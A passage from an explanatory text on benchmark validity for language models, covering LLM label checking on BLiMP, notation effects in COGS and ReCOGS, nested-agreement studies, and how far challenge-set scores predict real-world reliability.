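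The models were compared with panels of one, three and five people, using the votes of the remaining judges as the standard. In the table of BLiMP results, a pair is "doubtful" if at most half of the remaining judges chose the intended sentence.

| Checker | Agreement with the remaining judges' majority | Share of doubtful pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that were doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
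| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini, choice | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude, choice | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna, choice | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 19% |
| Claude, rating | 82.7% | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 81.2% | 38% | 9% |

With the choice method, the models agreed with the majority more often than five people did. But most of the labels are right, so a program that never flagged anything would agree about 95% of the time. Checking is meant to find the doubtful pairs, and the choice method missed at least 80% of them. The rating method found more, but it also flagged many good pairs. When Tang and Qu combined the last two columns into a single score, no model did as well as three people. There were only 19 doubtful pairs, so that comparison is imprecise, and for the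 best model the difference could be due to chance. The best result on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French also fell between the results for one person and for three.

The bigger worry is that the good pairs the models flagged were harder for language models than the ones they accepted, so removing them made the test easier. Tang and Qu tested ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on both datasets, using only pairs where most judges had chosen the intended sentence. Their main filter was Gemini's ratings. The ten models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs this filter flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged.

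The sentences in one French pair differ only in whether they use *copinages* or the English loanword *plugs*. Eleven of the twelve judges chose *copinages*, the intended word. Gemini's ratings and nearly all the other checks flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models gave the sentence with *copinages* the higher probability. Tang and Qu suggest that the checking models and the tested models share such preferences because they learned from similar text, but did not test this directly.

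The 18.9 points come mostly from French, which supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs. For English alone, the gap was 15.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 28.9. Pairs flagged by people also tend to be hard. In a follow-up analysis, the gap was 13.7 points for pairs flagged by one judge and 21.7 points for those flagged by a majority of three, so part of the effect doesn't depend on a model doing the flagging. But the Gemini filter flagged 19% of the good pairs and the three judges only 6%, so deleting the pairs the filter flags does far more damage.

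A repeat on 756 Dutch pairs, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points, and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random deletion did. Filtering by Gemini and filtering by people gave the same average accuracy on the English and Dutch sets, but on the French set the Gemini version was 3.4 points easier than the version filtered by people. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so this kind of filtering mainly distorts claims about how close models are to mastering grammar. Tang and Qu recommend sending the flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

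### The same meanings in a different notation

A model can also fail because of the form in which it has to answer. The clearest example is COGS, which Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built to test whether models can understand new combinations of familiar words and structures. The model translates an English sentence into a *logical form*, a formula for its meaning:

A cat smiled → cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

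The formula means that there is a cat and that the cat smiled. The small numbers are the positions of *cat* and *smiled* in the sentence, counting from zero. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected formula symbol for symbol.

A program generated the sentences from a grammar, with deliberate gaps in the training data. For example, *hedgehog* appears in training only as a subject, and the test sentences use it as an object. There are 21 such cases, each with 1,000 test sentences. Eighteen put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. The other three need a new structure. In two of them, clauses or phrases nest more deeply than in training. In the third, phrases like *on the plate* describe only objects in training, as in *Noah ate the cake on the plate*, and the model has to interpret sentences where they describe the subject, as in *The cake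 on the table burned*.

Kim and Linzen trained small LSTMs and transformers from scratch. The models scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences, but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations, and close to zero on the three cases with new structures. Later models did little better on those three cases. This repeated failure looked like strong evidence that neural networks can't build the meaning of a sentence from its parts.

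Some of the failure came from the training. Csordás and colleagues (2021) raised a transformer's score from 35% to 81% by training it for longer and changing how it represents word positions. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) examined the notation in *ReCOGS*. COGS models write x₁ as three symbols: an *x*, an underscore and a number. The *x* and the underscore never change, so removing them loses no information. Even so, removing them raised a transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared in training only on its own. It did not help an LSTM.

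Deeper nesting makes formulas longer, and longer sentences contain position numbers that never occur in training. If 47 is the highest number in the training data, the model has learned nothing about the symbol 48. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples and renumbered them, which added long formulas and high numbers to the training data but no deeper nesting. Their models then did far better on nested sentences than any published system. Kim and Linzen had considered whether the new numbers were the problem and found that only 0.5% of the errors on nested sentences were in the numbers alone. But in 90% of the errors, the model's output ended too early, which fits the idea that length was the obstacle.

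For subjects like *the cake on the table*, Wu and colleagues question whether the test was fair at all. If a learner sees such phrases only in objects, it may reasonably conclude that they belong only there, since languages often treat subjects and objects differently. The position numbers strengthen that impression, because objects come late in a sentence and have high numbers. The researchers tried several additions to the training data:

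| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front, and "um" added here and there | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Phrases like *painting the spaceship* added, with a new symbol in the formula | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same phrases, with a symbol the model already knows | 88.7% | 82.7% |

The second row is the best evidence that position numbers were part of the problem, because its changes shift the numbers without showing the model a subject with a phrase attached. The last two rows are weaker evidence because their added sentences include *A leaf painting the spaceship froze*, which directly teaches the model that a phrase can follow a subject.

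Wu and colleagues also built a revised test, ReCOGS, which replaces word positions with random numbers and accepts any consistent renumbering as correct. Models no longer scored zero on any part, but the test was still very hard for them. On subjects with an attached phrase, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Both models did better when the numbers again matched word positions, so the original notation had made some parts of COGS easier and others nearly impossible.

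Bayes' rule shows how much the notation can weaken the evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can't interpret *the cake on the table* as a subject, and that a model without this ability would always fail. If a model with the ability would fail 80% of the time because of the notation, a failure raises the probability that the ability is missing to only 56%. If a model with the ability would fail just 10% of the time, the probability rises to 91%.

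### Instructions and practice

Comparisons with people raise a similar problem, because people usually get instructions before an experiment and often some practice. This mattered in a dispute about nested sentences such as *The keys that the man holds are old*, where one subject and verb come between another subject and its verb. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that a neural language model could handle agreement with only one level of nesting, though its errors partly resembled people's.

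Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four transformers. The models were nearly perfect when the inner subject and verb were close together, but their accuracy fell below chance when three more words separated the two, as in *The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are old*. Below-chance accuracy means the models tended to prefer the wrong verb form, so they weren't guessing. The researchers took this as a sign that transformers fall short when a task depends on sentence structure.

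Lampinen (2022) argued that a fair comparison with people should give models something like the instructions and practice that human subjects get, so he put a few examples in the prompt. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of this debate, his results suggest that with such examples, transformers can handle complex nested sentences as well as people. The results also suggest that people may need some experience with the task before they do well on the hardest sentences.

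The examples may teach the model a pattern that works only on this test, as the inoculation experiments showed can happen on other tasks, but practice could do the same for people. Lampinen's results are good evidence against the claim that transformers can't handle such sentences. They don't show that a model will get the verb right when such a sentence appears in ordinary text, where nobody supplies examples first.

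### What a pass shows

How strongly a pass suggests that a model has learned the rule depends on how likely a model without the rule would be to pass as well. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has learned the rule, and that models with the rule pass 95% of the time. If models without it pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 95%. If the model was already trained on sentences from the same templates, models without the rule might pass 80% of the time, and a pass raises the probability to only 54%. BERT's near-perfect HANS scores after extra training are open to this doubt, as are the scores of newer models that may have been trained on HANS.

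Simple baselines help estimate how often models succeed without having learned the rule. On BLiMP's irregular verbs, for example, a model that only counts word sequences does nearly as well as GPT-2, so GPT-2's score is little evidence that it has learned the rule.

A model can also get a high average from the parts of a test that don't require the rule. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that the COGS cases with new words in familiar structures only require a model to learn to fill fixed templates. Those are 18 of the 21 cases, so a model could score 86% without handling any new structure correctly. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on the original COGS scored 81% overall, but 0%, 0.4% and 8.4% on the three cases with new structures.

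### From the test to ordinary use

How much a failure matters in use depends on how often the construction occurs. A model's overall error rate is:

error rate = Σ (share of inputs of each kind × error rate on that kind)

A model's score on a challenge set doesn't show how much a weakness affects its overall error rate in use, because that depends on how common such inputs are. A model might get 88% of HANS-like inputs wrong, as BERT did with the non-entailments, and 10% of everything else. If one input in 1,000 is HANS-like, the overall error rate is 10.1%, and fixing the problem completely would lower it by less than 0.1 points. If the model checks contracts full of *if* and *unless*, and one input in ten is HANS-like, the overall error rate is 17.8%, and fixing the problem would roughly halve it.

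Some challenge sets include sentences that almost nobody writes. COGS includes sentences with up to 12 levels of nesting, while Kim and Linzen, who built COGS, cite evidence that three to five levels occur in real text. Their models also failed almost completely at those depths, so the unrealistic sentences don't explain the low scores.

Models may do badly on a challenge set and still cope well with ordinary changes in text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of change. A *background shift* changes features unrelated to the label, as when a model trained on film reviews receives restaurant reviews. A *semantic shift* changes the features that determine the label, for instance when the new texts belong to categories absent from training.

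The researchers fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa on one dataset and tested it on others. After training on film reviews, it was just as accurate on reviews of local businesses, with 94.4% compared with 93.8%. A model trained on MNLI lost only 4.4 points on SNLI's photo captions, although one trained on SNLI lost 12.2 points on MNLI. Yet in the tests by Tu and colleagues, a RoBERTa of the same size got about a quarter of HANS wrong. A model can therefore do well on a new topic, such as photo captions, while still relying on the heuristics that HANS tests for.

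A system that recognized unfamiliar input could ask for help. The same study compared two ways to recognize it. One treats an input as unfamiliar if the classifier has low confidence in its answer, and the other if a language model assigns the text a low probability. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a new kind of text as less familiar than a known kind, so guessing would score 50%. When the training data was film reviews and the new texts were business reviews, the language model scored 98.7% and the confidence method 57.5%. When the new texts were news stories from new categories, the confidence method did better, scoring 78.9% compared with 60.2%.

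Both methods generally failed on challenge sets such as HANS. If a shortcut strongly favors an answer, the classifier is confident in that answer even when it's wrong. The language model handles repetition poorly because repetition makes a text more predictable, and every HANS hypothesis repeats words from its premise. A system that relies on these methods would therefore often give no warning when a heuristic leads it to a wrong answer.

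A pass on one challenge set tells us even less about reliability in use, because the set covers so few of the ways in which a model can go wrong. Bowman and Dahl set out what a benchmark would need before we could draw that broader conclusion:

- Good performance on it should imply robust performance on the same task with the same kind of text.
- Its labels should be accurate and unambiguous.
- It should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
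- It should reveal harmful social biases, and not reward models for having them.

A benchmark meets the first condition only if it includes the full range of language people use in that setting. HANS, which tests three heuristics with short sentences, was never meant to cover that range. Bowman and Dahl accept that expert-written sets are useful for studying particular failures, but they object to using such sets as general benchmarks because experts tend to write about phenomena they already study.

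They also object to benchmarks that consist of one model's errors. Such a set leaves out whatever that model already does well, so a new model could be worse at those things without losing any points. It could also score higher just by making different mistakes.

Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks, whose test data comes from the same source as the training data. But SNLI and MNLI were benchmarks of this kind, and for years their test scores did not reveal the shortcuts. The proposal therefore depends on another of their requirements, that a dataset be free enough of give-away patterns that no model can approach human scores without the intended skills. They admit they know of no simple test for whether a benchmark validly measures a model's ability.
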